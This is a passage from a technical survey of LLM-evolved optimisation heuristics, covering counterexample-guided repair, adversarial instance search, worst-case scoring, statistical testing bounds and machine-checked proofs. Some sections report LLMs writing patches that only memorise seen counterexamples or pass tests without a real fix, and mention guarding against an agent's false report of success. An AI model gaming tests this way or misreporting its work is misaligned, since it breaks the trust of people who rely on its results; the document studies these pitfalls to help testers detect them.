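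The checker explores the moves that lower h and stops at the first state that breaks a condition. The LLM then receives that state, its value, and the value of every state one action away. The prompt also contains the planning task and all earlier attempts with their failures.

In one example, block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The LLM's first function counts two actions for each misplaced block, subtracts one if the arm is holding a block, and adds two if the held block's destination isn't ready.

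| State | First function | Repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| After lifting block 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After lifting block 3 | 5 | 5 |

With the first function, both possible moves raise the value from 4 to 5, so hill climbing is stuck at the start. The violation makes the mistake easy to see, because the function accounts for the blocked place only after the arm has lifted a block. The repaired function adds the two extra actions in the start state, where each block is already in the other's way.

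The test covered ten kinds of planning problem with 90 tasks each, most of them much larger than the training tasks. The main alternative generated 25 functions for each kind of problem with the same model and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. Another version used the repair loop but told the LLM only which task had failed and how many states had been searched. Best-first search, unlike hill climbing, can go back and try another path.

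| Method | Solved with best-first search | Solved with hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a widely used hand-made heuristic | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 functions | 573 | 430 |
| Repair guided by solved tasks | 573 | 412 |
| Repair guided by violations | Not tested | 623 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same model and loop. The difference in their results came from the violations, although best-of-25 did better with hill climbing on three of the ten problems.

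The repair loop also required less computation, with an average of 3.4 candidates per problem and 10.75 minutes to evaluate them. The earlier paper on the best-of-25 method reports 206 processor hours per problem, about 1,150 times as much. The loop needed fewer candidates partly because the best-of-25 method always generates 25, even for easy problems. It also saved time because checking is generally faster than scoring. A checker can reject a bad candidate at the first violation, while a score requires running each candidate on all the tasks.

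If the check runs for more than 30 seconds on a training task without finding a violation, the function passes, so passing doesn't prove that no violation exists. On the test tasks, hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 runs, but about 830 runs ended without a plan, nearly all because time ran out. The runs that timed out could still have reached a violation if they had continued.

This kind of feedback would suit packing too. A checker could test whether at most one bin is half full or less and, if not, return the two offending bins and the placement that led to them. A gap on a 1,000-item instance doesn't identify the mistaken placement.

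The same research group has since replaced the check on training tasks with proofs, though for a different property. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write planning functions, along with proofs that these functions never overestimate the remaining cost. A standard search method using such a function always finds the lowest-cost plan if it finishes. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs for all 13 kinds of problem, and they cover tasks of any size that meet stated assumptions. The planner tests these assumptions before each search, which exposed a faulty task in a competition's training set where one robot could move onto a tile occupied by another. A separate program rebuilds and checks the agent's output, so a false report of success has no effect. But a proof of this kind doesn't make the search fast. The planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks,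 compared with 221 for the leading optimal planner.

### Patches that memorise the counterexamples

An LLM that sees a list of failures may write a patch that fixes only those failures. Another patch for first-fit could forbid a 1% item and a 49% item from sharing a bin. The patched program packs all twelve orders of the four items into two bins, so its recovery is 100% and its damage is zero. But if the smallest item is 2% instead of 1%, the program wastes a bin again. RouteRepair's test can't detect this by itself because it measures recovery on the same instances that the LLM saw.

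Patches for ordinary software have the same problem. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026) describes a bug that showed up in the call `createCopy(0, -1)`. The developers fixed it by making the program copy its data properly, while an LLM only added a narrow rule that avoided the failure in that call. Such a patch can pass every test the developers wrote. Overfitted patches account for about 16% of the repair errors the study observed.

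Unnecessary checks can also introduce bugs. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program that read a message without checking that enough bytes remained. One check would have been enough, but the LLM added six. One of the extra checks made the program skip the time field in some incomplete messages and then read part of the time as status data. All the tests still passed because none used such a message.

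Random samples from a failing region will usually expose a patch that recognises only exact sizes. The samples should also include instances outside the region, because a patch may fit the region's borders just as closely. For the first-fit patch above, a tester could vary the smallest item from 1% to 5%. It also helps to withhold all results from one search method, so that the LLM never sees the kind of input that method tends to find.

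### When the average is the wrong test of success

Adding inputs on which the heuristic does badly may achieve little if the evolutionary loop still selects by average score. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi and colleagues studied a program that decides whether to accept each request for a batch of GPU work without knowing how many more requests will come. The old program accepts requests in order of arrival. Claude Opus 5 wrote the new programs, and the team tested them on real request streams from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

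| What the loop rewards | Average improvement | Streams on which the new program is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the old program | 29.8% | 7.5% |
| The same, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Under 0.01% |

The first two kinds of program reject low-value requests to leave room for better ones. This works well on long streams but leaves capacity unused on short ones. The agent saw such failures on the added streams, but large gains elsewhere still outweighed them. Zhou and colleagues avoided this in their AIChilles experiment by penalising any candidate with a known weakness, but they too lost much of the average gain.

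The rule in the last row can also serve as an acceptance test for a repair. For each instance, the tester computes

Δ(I) = new program's cost on I − old program's cost on I

and accepts the new program if the average of the largest 5% of these differences is below zero. This needs no optimum. Unlike RouteRepair's test, it doesn't let a large number of unaffected instances dilute a rare disaster.

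But the test is too strict for many repairs. If the old program is already optimal on more than 5% of instances, no replacement can beat it there, so the average of the worst 5% of differences can't fall below zero. First-fit is optimal in ten of the twelve orders, so even a perfect repair would score zero and fail. For a program that fails only occasionally, it makes more sense to require that the worst differences be no greater than zero and to test separately for improvement on the known failures.

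### Choosing a program at run time

Robusta produces one heuristic for each region, so the operator needs a way to choose which one to run. Karimi and colleagues suggest either checking which region the traffic belongs to or running several heuristics in parallel and keeping the best result. Checking takes less computing power, but it relies on the regions' borders being right. Running several avoids that problem because the operator can measure how much traffic each solution carries.

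The second option also allows a simple safeguard, running the old program as well and using its answer whenever the new one's is worse. In the four-node example above, this would restore the 90 lost units. In the 2026 experiments, all five programs that Karimi and colleagues obtained for packing items known in advance compared their answers with the old program's. The safeguard keeps quality from falling below the old level, but it doesn't limit running time. Many of the programs evolved to choose server locations exceeded their time limit on new instances.

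Neither option works for online packing, because a program can't undo a placement after seeing the result. It has to choose a heuristic beforehand, based on what is known about the input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, divided online bin packing into 4,500 classes by number of items, bin capacity, average item size, size distribution and order of arrival. They used the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to evolve a heuristic for each of 3,150 classes, then tested the collection on the remaining 1,350. For each new instance, the system finds the most similar classes and picks one of their heuristics.

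| How the system chooses | Average excess over the lower bound |
|---|---|
| One EoH heuristic for everything | 10.84% |
| Best-fit for everything | 10.85% |
| A random choice among the similar classes | 4.95% |
| The most similar class | 4.88% |
| An LLM chooses among them | 4.78% |
| A small neural network chooses among them | 4.62% |

Having specialised heuristics matters far more than choosing carefully among them, since a random choice among similar classes provides about 95% of the benefit. This should help a tester who is unsure where the borders between regions lie, at least when neighbouring regions need similar treatment. The LLM takes around five seconds to choose and does slightly worse than a two-layer neural network.

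However, the comparison gives the specialised heuristics information that best-fit doesn't use. Someone must know in advance roughly how many items will come and whether they will arrive sorted by size. An operator with a stable daily workload may know this, but one facing unpredictable jobs won't. If the forecast is wrong, the system may pick a heuristic designed for a very different input.

Evolving a heuristic for a specific class also does not reliably produce the best one for that class. After evolving a heuristic for each class, Zhang and colleagues also tried the heuristics of the 20 most similar classes on it and kept the best. On new instances from classes used in evolution, this reduced the average excess from 7.01% to 4.67%, so in many classes a heuristic evolved for a similar class beat the class's own. Robusta could run the same check with little computation by trying each regional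 heuristic on the other regions.

Alizadeh and colleagues propose a selector that would predict which heuristic has the smallest gap on an incoming instance, but they haven't built it. The selector could learn from the bad inputs that LENS finds. It would also need testing, since a wrong prediction could send an instance to the heuristic that handles it worst.

With stronger models, a separate program for each region may no longer be worthwhile. Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta's approach with three other ways of organising coding agents, using the worst-5% score for all four. One of them, sequential repair, starts from a finished heuristic and adds fixes for regions where it is still no better than the old program. The improvements in the worst 5% differed by 17% between the four approaches with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but by 6% with Opus 5. The choice of what to reward still had a large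 effect with Opus 5.

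## Searching for new failures while the heuristic evolves

Robusta found its bad inputs by searching against the original heuristic, then tested every later version on the same ones. Once all surviving programs handle these inputs, they score the same on them, so the inputs no longer help to choose between programs. Any rewrite can also introduce new failures that nobody has looked for.

The first-fit patch for the four-item example shows how quickly this can happen. It always opens a new bin for the second item, which fixes the order 1%, 49%, 51%, 51% but wastes a bin on 1%, 51%, 49%, 51%. Testing only the first order gives no reason to reject the patch, but searching again will reveal the second. The loop can then favour a better rule that opens a new bin for the second item only if that item is smaller than half a bin. This rule packs all twelve orders into two bins.

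### The best heuristic under the worst instance

A loop of this kind pursues the max-min objective:

choose h to maximise [ minimum of score(h, I) over all permitted instances I ]

Here h is a heuristic, and higher scores are better. If the score is a gap, lower is better, and the aim is to minimise the worst-case gap. In the max-min version, the adversary chooses an instance after seeing the heuristic, so each heuristic is tested on the instance that is worst for it. Ordinary evolution maximises the average score over a fixed set of instances.

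Solving the inner problem exactly for every candidate would take far too long, so practical systems alternate between evolving heuristics against the current instances and searching for instances on which the best heuristic does badly. They add those instances to the set before evolving further.

The result depends heavily on which instances are allowed. If the input may also end after the 1% and 49% items, every online program has a worst-case gap of at least one bin, so the objective can't be used to distinguish the better rule from first-fit.

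### How RAISE limits the adversary

*RAISE* (June 2026) permits only instances close to the training data. An LLM evolves a population of ten heuristics with prompts like those of EoH. Every five generations, a small evolutionary search without an LLM looks for item sizes on which the current best heuristic does badly. RAISE adds the worst instance it finds to the scoring set and rescores the whole population.

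The distance between two instances a and b, each described by n numbers, is the average difference between them:

d(a, b) = (1/n) × Σ |aⱼ − bⱼ|

For packing, aⱼ most naturally means the share of items with size j. With bins of 200 units, n is 200, and a distance limit of 0.002 lets the shares change by 0.4 in total. Each item that changes size lowers one share and raises another, so up to 20% of the items can change size. On this reading, a limit of 0.010 would exclude nothing, because it allows a total change of 2, the most that any two distributions can differ.

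The search doesn't adjust 200 shares separately. It describes each candidate distribution with 18 numbers between 0 and 1:

- Nine set the weights of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items, two separate clusters or a single peak. Subtracting 0.5 from each number gives the weight, so 0.8 adds 0.3 times the shape, 0.5 leaves it out and 0.1 subtracts 0.4 times the shape.
- Eight adjust details of the shapes, such as where the peak lies.
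- One changes the number of items by up to 10%.

RAISE adds the weighted shapes to the average training distribution. If the result's distance from the nearest training instance exceeds a limit, RAISE shrinks every change by the same factor until the distance equals the limit. For example, if the distance is 0.008 and the limit is 0.002, RAISE keeps a quarter of each change, so a size whose share would have risen from 1% to 5% rises to 2%.

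This encoding lets the search run with little computation but also restricts what it can find. RAISE draws the items at random from the resulting distribution, so it can produce an unlucky order of arrival only by chance. It also couldn't have exposed the OR1 rule's weakness on short inputs, since it changes the number of items by at most 10%.

### Packing results at four distances

The training set had five instances, each with 5,000 Weibull-distributed items. The table gives the average waste on five other distributions, again with 5,000 items and bins of 200 units. Waste is the percentage of bins used beyond the lower bound. EoH-S is a version of EoH evolved on 128 varied instances.

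| Method | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.776 |
| Best-fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.948 |
| EoH-S | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.828 |
| RAISE, distance 0.001 | 3.81 | 4.23 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.859 |
| RAISE, distance 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.671 |
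| RAISE, distance 0.005 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 2.021 |
| RAISE, distance 0.010 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 1.930 |

For every 1,000 bins in the lower bound, EoH wastes about 48, best-fit 19 and RAISE 17 at its best distance. Most of RAISE's improvement over EoH therefore only catches up with best-fit. The same is true of the headline result in *RAISE*, a 19-fold reduction in waste from 5.30% to 0.27% on exponential sizes, where best-fit wastes 0.30%.

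The distance limit has a large effect on average waste, which falls, rises and falls again as the limit widens. Only a limit of 0.002 clearly beats best-fit, and the comparison that identifies it uses the test distributions. An operator who doesn't know how the workload will change couldn't choose the limit this way. EoH-S does nearly as well without any adversarial search, provided that someone can supply varied instances.

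Still, adding the search for hard instances to the evolution loop cuts average waste over all sizes tested from 3.60% to 1.95%. RAISE beats best-fit at all four bin capacities with 5,000 or 10,000 items, but best-fit wins at three of the four with 1,000 items. On job scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE and EoH differ by about 1% or less.

The packing rule that RAISE evolved also differs from FunSearch's OR1 rule. It mostly uses ratios instead of fixed thresholds such as 7 and 21 units, and it estimates the size of future items as 60% of the current item's size. A reviewer should still read the code carefully, because the term named `mid_sliver_penalty` is a bonus despite its name: it raises the score of bins that would have little space left.

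### Why RAISE has no worst-case guarantee

The objective uses the minimum score, but RAISE ranks heuristics by their mean score over all instances collected so far. According to *RAISE*, single outliers can otherwise dominate selection and make it unstable.

As in ordinary evolution, a heuristic can have a good average score and still do very badly on one instance. Using the minimum score instead wouldn't provide a guarantee either, because each search tries only 32 candidate instances. The packing tests also average over random instances and never search for the instance where the finished program does worst.

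### Evolving the instance generators too

Nikoleit and colleagues evolved programs that generate hard instances for a fixed heuristic. Three other systems let the heuristics change in response. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to routing problems. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASRO, which treats the contest between heuristics and instance generators as a formal game. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) evolves instances that distinguish one heuristic from another.

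| System | Who plays against whom | What it keeps between rounds | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACEvo | Heuristics against instance generators | The best programs on both sides, a few unusual ones and the LLM's notes | Gap of 8.1% on its own hard 500-city maps, against 10.4% for the best rival |
| ASRO | A weighted mix of heuristics against a weighted mix of generators | Every program that joins either pool | 12.45% excess bins on a hard packing benchmark with small items first, against 40.02% for EoH |
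| MOSAIC | Two heuristics against each other, on instances evolved to favour one of them | A specialist heuristic, up to three instances and written insights for each type of instance | Gap of 12.2% on 200-city maps, against 15.2% for the best rival |

ACEvo had an advantage on the hard maps because its own generators produced them, so its heuristics, unlike its rivals', had evolved against such maps. Its lead also shrinks as the maps get larger, with a gap of 7.67% against 7.79% on maps of 1,000 cities. On the TSPLIB benchmark, ACEvo did best or tied on most maps. Duan and colleagues write that it always had the lowest gap, but their table contains exceptions, such as a 439-city map where ACEvo's gap is 0.60% and ReEvo's is 0.13%.

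ASRO runs for eight rounds, each with four steps.

1. It runs every heuristic on instances from every generator and enters the average gaps in a matrix.
2. It computes a probability for each program. The heuristics' probabilities make the expected gap as small as possible against the worst generator, and the generators' make it as large as possible against the best heuristic.
3. An LLM evolves a new heuristic against the mix of generators and a new generator against the mix of heuristics.
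4. Both new programs join their pools.

The packing example gives a small matrix if each generator always produces one order. The entries are wasted bins.

| Heuristic | 1%, 49%, 51%, 51% | 1%, 51%, 49%, 51% |
|---|---|---|
| First-fit | 1 | 0 |
| New bin for every second item | 0 | 1 |

Each side does best by mixing its two options equally, which gives an expected gap of half a bin. The LLM must then write a heuristic that does well on an equal mix of both orders. Either old heuristic would waste half a bin on average on this mix, while the rule that checks the second item's size would waste none.

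The result for packing with small items first shows how much the choice of order can matter. Best-fit and first-fit also waste 40.02% on this benchmark. When the same items arrive in random order, ASRO wastes 8.06%, only slightly less than EoH's 8.40%. ASRO's generators control the order as well as the sizes, and Ke and colleagues prompted the LLM to make the order difficult.

MOSAIC scores each instance by the cost of one heuristic's solution divided by the cost of the other's. It first evolves instances with a high ratio, then instances with a low one. A decision tree identifies the features that separate the two groups, and a grid stores the better heuristic for each combination of features.

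But new instances account for only a small part of MOSAIC's advantage, and keeping a grid of specialist heuristics contributes more. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the instances fixed, the average gap rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. When they replaced the grid with a single population, it rose to 13.12%. The main result also uses the best of three heuristics on each instance, which an online packing program can't do.

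### Going round in circles

A loop that tests heuristics only on the latest adversarial input can cycle between the same heuristics indefinitely. In the matrix above, first-fit fails on the first order, so the loop switches to the patch. The patch fails on the second order, so the loop returns to first-fit.

Ke and colleagues tested a version of ASRO that kept only the latest heuristic and generator. On TSPLIB maps of 201 to 500 cities, its gap was 1.06%, compared with 0.67% for the full system and 1.99% for EoH. The ranking was the same on smaller and larger maps. These results are consistent with cycling but don't prove it, because Ke and colleagues don't report whether old weaknesses returned. Running each new heuristic against all earlier generators would show whether they did, and ASRO already runs these tests to fill its matrix.

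ACEvo is more prone to cycling because, as Gungordu and colleagues point out, it creates new instances in every round and doesn't store the old ones. It keeps successful generators, but selection may drop a generator once the current heuristics can handle its instances, even if a later heuristic would fail on them again. RAISE keeps its old instances, so a returning weakness lowers the score, though the instance that exposes it is only one of many.

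### Instances too artificial to matter

An adversarial search may concentrate on inputs that no user will send. RAISE's limit on distance from the training data should prevent this, but the evidence for the limit is contradictory. Removing the distance check raised average waste only from 1.95% to 2.01%. Skipping the step that shrinks distant candidates raised it to 5.96%, which is worse than with no adversarial search. Both changes let the search move far from the training data, so it is hard to see why their effects differ so much. The tables in *RAISE* give no spread over repeated runs, and chance may explain part of the difference.

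As a simpler safeguard, ASRO draws at least 30% of its packing instances and 40% of its maps from an ordinary random generator. In tests on maps, Ke and colleagues found that a very small share of random instances could make heuristics overfit to the adversarial ones, while a very large share limited the benefit.

The best evidence that artificial instances can still be useful comes from benchmarks that the generators did not help create. On TSPLIB maps of 501 to 1,000 cities, ASRO's gap was 1.43% and EoH's was 3.40%. However, the packing heuristics that Karimi and colleagues evolved against the worst small instances did not transfer well to larger ones. None of the four systems in this section has been tested on an operator's recorded workload.

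### The price in average performance

ASRO beat EoH even on the distributions EoH was evolved for. It cut excess bins from 1.56% to 1.20% on Weibull items, and the gap on uniformly random maps from 0.27% to 0.05%. In principle, a program chosen for its worst case should do no better on average than the best program chosen for its average, so EoH evidently hadn't found the best program for its own distribution. The varied opponents helped ASRO find a better one. ACEvo gave up little on standard maps of 400 to 1,000 cities, where its gap was never more than about 0.12 percentage points above the best rival's.

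The RAISE table shows a clearer trade-off, in which waste on lognormal sizes rose whenever waste on uniform sizes fell, and vice versa. At the four distances, waste was 3.8%, 2.0%, 2.8% and 1.7% on uniform sizes, and 0.8%, 1.3%, 1.0% and 2.1% on lognormal sizes. In its introduction, *RAISE* calls the method competitive on the training instances, but the packing tables leave out the training distribution, so they don't show whether the method loses any performance there. The scheduling and routing tables do include it, and at the size used for training, RAISE and EoH are within 1% of each other.

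Stricter scoring can sacrifice much more of the average improvement. In Karimi and colleagues' experiment with GPU requests, scoring by the worst 5% of differences lost more than half of it. The four systems here select by some kind of average, over collected instances, weighted generators or regions of the grid. This probably explains why they lose so little, but it also gives them less protection against a single disastrous input.

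### The cost of computing optima

An adversary that looks for large gaps needs a reference solution for every new instance. For packing, Ke and colleagues use the optimum when a solver can prove it and a lower bound otherwise. For vehicle routing, they use the best solution another program finds within a time limit. They warn that these approximations add noise and can hide differences between generators.

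RAISE avoids computing the optimum by using a lower bound, the total item size divided by the bin capacity. A complete run takes about two hours and $1.79 of LLM calls, one cent more than EoH. But the lower bound can be far below the optimum. With 1,000 items that each fill 51% of a bin, the bound is 510 bins and the optimum is 1,000, so every program appears to use at least 96% more bins than necessary. Under mean scoring, an instance like this adds the same amount to the score of every sensible program, so it doesn't help the loop choose between them. Under minimum scoring, it would be the worst instance for all of them, so they would all get the same score. The distance limit helps by keeping the search away from such extreme instances.

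ASRO needs computing time for many more programs as well as for the references. With the published settings, a packing run generates about 4,800 programs, compared with 1,000 for RAISE. To check whether the extra computing explained the results, Ke and colleagues gave ASRO and EoH 2,200 seconds each on the travelling salesman problem. ASRO still did better. On maps of 201 to 500 cities, its gap was 0.94%, compared with 1.99% for EoH, but on maps of more than 1,000 cities its lead was smaller, with a gap of 3.99% compared with 4.20%.

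MOSAIC doesn't need the optimum during the search because it compares two heuristics with each other. The 51% items would give a ratio of 1, so the adversary would get no reward for them. But an instance on which both heuristics do equally badly also gives a ratio of 1, so MOSAIC can't find a weakness that all its heuristics share.

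## What tests on chosen inputs can establish

When tests find no more failures, how strongly that supports running the evolved program depends on how the tester chose the inputs. If the program passes on a random sample of the workload, the tester can estimate an upper bound on how often it will fail. An adversarial search gives no such bound, but it can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

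### The failure rate after n clean runs

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently at random. The probability that none of them fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

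If none of n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 runs. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. This bound is much tighter than the margin from the DKW formula for sampling slices of a failing region, because it applies only when nothing fails. With 738 samples, the DKW margin is five percentage points, while 738 clean runs bound the failure rate at about 0.4%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 runs.

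The rule covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose the program always handles one kind of job list badly, and that kind makes up 0.1% of a data centre's lists. A random sample of 3,000 lists has a 5% chance of including none of that kind. If a new customer then raises that share to 10%, the program fails on one list in ten, even though the tester's calculation was correct. The samples must also be independent. Job lists recorded on a single afternoon may all come from the same few customers, so a tester can learn much less from 3,000 of them than from 3,000 lists recorded in different weeks.

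### A fault in a rare branch

Imagine a packing program with a faulty branch that runs only when the first two items both measure exactly 137 units. If sizes are uniformly random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, this happens on one instance in a million. The chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 random runs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

| Clean random runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of hitting this fault |
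|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

Three million runs take under an hour if each takes a millisecond, but 35 days if each needs an optimum that takes a second to compute. A fault that affects one instance in a million would occur about ten times a day in a scheduler that handles ten million instances daily.

Symbolic execution can find the same fault almost immediately because it works from the conditions in the code, so the rarity of the input doesn't matter.

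### Why an adversarial search gives no failure rate

A search that tries 1,000 inputs and finds 400 failures does not show that the program fails on 40% of inputs, because the search is designed to move towards inputs that cause failures. A better search would have found more failures in the same program.

A failing region gives a lower bound on the failure rate, equal to the probability that the workload falls in the region multiplied by the share of the region that fails. For first-fit on four items, XPlain's region gives a lower bound of one in 150 million (a third of one in 50 million), but the true rate is one in 48.

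A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a tester initially thinks the program has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault. If the search detects such faults 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If it detects them only 10% of the time, the chance is still 0.45/0.95, or 47%. Weak searches do occur. For example, MetaEase missed a large gap on the B4 network when it started from GPT-5's suggestions.

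### Measuring a search with planted faults

A tester can estimate how well a search detects mistakes by making copies of the program, putting one known mistake in each, and counting how many it finds. For a packing rule, the mistakes might be a threshold that is slightly too high or a loop that skips the last bin.

The 3/n rule applies here too. If a search finds all 30 planted faults, it probably misses at most about 10% of faults of that kind. Each copy needs at least one input known to expose its fault, because otherwise the tester can't distinguish a failed search from a harmless edit.

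Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, used planted faults to evaluate specifications. They had GPT-5.5 write variants of correct programs with one bug each, and kept only those that returned a wrong output on at least one test. This gave 779 faulty programs for 161 tasks. They then checked how many of these programs each specification would reject. A similar collection could be used to compare how well MetaEase, LENS and random search find faults in one evolved heuristic.

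The result means little unless the faults resemble real ones. Lahiri (2026) says in *Intent Formalization* that altered outputs should reflect the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. To make their faults realistic, Dai and colleagues combined 969 written variants with 1,618 wrong answers that people had submitted to programming contests for a second set of tasks. For evolved heuristics, discarded programs from the same evolution run would be a good source of faults, since their mistakes come from the same LLM and evaluator.

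### Choosing a winner on the same tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester picked the program before seeing the results, but evolution keeps the program with the best results.

Suppose every candidate fails on 1% of inputs, and a tester runs each on 300 random inputs. Each candidate then has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of passing every test. As the number of candidates grows, it soon becomes likely that at least one will pass every test. The middle column below assumes that the candidates' results are independent.

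| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one has a clean record | 95% bound that allows for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.3% |

A tester who picks the clean program out of 100 and applies the 3/n rule will report a failure rate of at most 1% as if the evidence were strong, but a clean record was almost certain to turn up. The last column corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the k candidates:

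p ≈ ln(k/0.05) / n

The correction takes relatively few extra inputs, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of k. With 1,000 candidates, bringing the bound back to 1% takes about 990 inputs instead of 300.

The correction requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test results, and a repair loop can break this condition. If the LLM's only feedback is that a version failed, and testing stops at the first version that passes, the correction still works. The twentieth version then depends only on the fact that the first nineteen failed, so the LLM could have written all twenty in advance. But if the feedback includes the failing inputs, the LLM can write a patch for exactly those. With 300 inputs and a failure rate of 1%, about three inputs fail, and a version that patches only those can pass all 300 and still fail on almost 1% of new inputs.

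Average scores have a similar problem. If 25 equally good programs are each measured with an independent standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the one with the highest score will look about 0.4 points better than it is. The best-scoring of RAISE's four distance limits probably looks slightly too good for this reason.

Selection can also favour the competing planner. Pereira and colleagues compared their planner, whose heuristics come with proofs, with the planner Scorpion. They set two of Scorpion's time budgets to the values at which it had solved the most test tasks in earlier trials. This gave Scorpion a slight advantage, so the comparison probably understates their planner's lead.

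The simplest remedy is to keep a sample that nobody looks at until the program is final, and to test on it only once. If the program fails and is repaired, the next version needs a new sample. An operator whose system records new requests every day can collect one by waiting.

### Errors that more inputs cannot reveal

All of these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a failure. If the specification is wrong, testing more inputs will not correct the resulting wrong verdict.

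The limits on permitted inputs can be wrong. If a validator wrongly rejects packing items smaller than 20 units, neither random testing nor an adversarial search will try the 5-unit items on which FunSearch's OR1 rule wastes bins. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case, a specification that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every incorrect one. But no input could meet its input condition, so it excluded every input the program had to handle. They wrote the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often LLMs make this mistake. To catch it, they recommend separately measuring the share of required inputs that the specification permits.

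The reference can also be wrong, even when experts wrote it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model writes a specification, a program and a proof for each of 161 tasks. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Earlier work that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18. The audit found more because AI agents compared each reference with the task description while trying to prove that the reference matched a specification of their own.

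Some requirements, such as the rule that two copies of a database must not share a machine, appear in neither the specification nor the user's description. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that these gaps are hard to close because comparing the two does not reveal them. If the description had contained the missing requirement, the specification would probably contain it too.

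### What a machine-checked bound covers

A formal proof removes the uncertainty of sampling because it covers every permitted input. A solver that closes its bound on the largest gap proves how large that gap can be, but only for the one network or instance size in its model. A proof about the algorithm itself can cover inputs of any size.

*Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* (Shyamsunder, 2026) gives such a proof for inlining, where a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining removes the overhead of the call but makes the program longer, which can overfill the processor's instruction cache. Choosing the best set of calls to inline is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, so compilers use heuristics.

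In Shyamsunder's model, each call is either inlined or left alone, and each choice uses certain cache lines. The delay on a line grows linearly with the number of calls that use it. The heuristic goes through the calls and switches any whose own delay would fall, until no switch helps. The proof checker Rocq confirmed two guarantees:

- The total delay at the end is at most 2.5 times the smallest possible.
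- The heuristic stops after at most E(AN² + BN) switches, where N is the number of calls, E is the number of cache lines, and A and B are the largest coefficients in the linear delays.

The second guarantee holds because every switch lowers one global measure by at least 1. The measure is a whole number that starts no higher than the formula's value and can't fall below zero. With 10 calls, 5 cache lines and A = B = 1, the heuristic stops after at most 5 × 110 = 550 switches.

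Testing could not establish either statement, but both are about the model, which leaves out the time that inlining saves and assumes that the copied code contains no further calls to consider. A real compiler could satisfy the theorem and still produce slow programs. The factor of 2.5 is loose, as Shyamsunder acknowledges, because it has to hold for every cache and every layout of the code.

### Proofs that LLMs write for heuristics

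In Shyamsunder's case the heuristic was a simplified version of one that people had designed. Pereira and colleagues had an LLM write both the heuristic and the proof, at an average cost of $17.30 and 70 minutes for each kind of planning problem. One of the 13 heuristics estimates how many actions a lift needs to deliver its passengers:

h = 2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + floors still to visit

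A waiting passenger needs two actions, one to board and one to leave, and a passenger already aboard needs only the second. With three passengers waiting, two aboard and four floors to visit, every plan needs at least 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 actions. The agent proved that h never overestimates by showing that h is zero at the goal and that no single action lowers it by more than one.

Proving that a heuristic never overestimates doesn't show that it is useful, because a function that always returns zero never overestimates either. Pereira and colleagues accepted a heuristic only if it also did better than Scorpion on the training tasks. Three of the 1,170 test tasks broke the assumptions behind the proofs, and the planner rejected them. The guarantee also relies on software that the proof doesn't check, including Lean's compiler and the code that reads the task files.

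In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026), LLM agents designed search algorithms and proved bounds on their expected running time, without a score or any experiment comparing the algorithms. Of 15 runs with frontier models, 12 ended with a proof that Lean accepted. The proved bounds can be far above the real running time. For one simple problem with n unknown bits, the agent proved a bound proportional to n³, although its algorithm needs only about n log n steps. When n is 100, that is 1,000,000 steps instead of about 460, ignoring constant factors.

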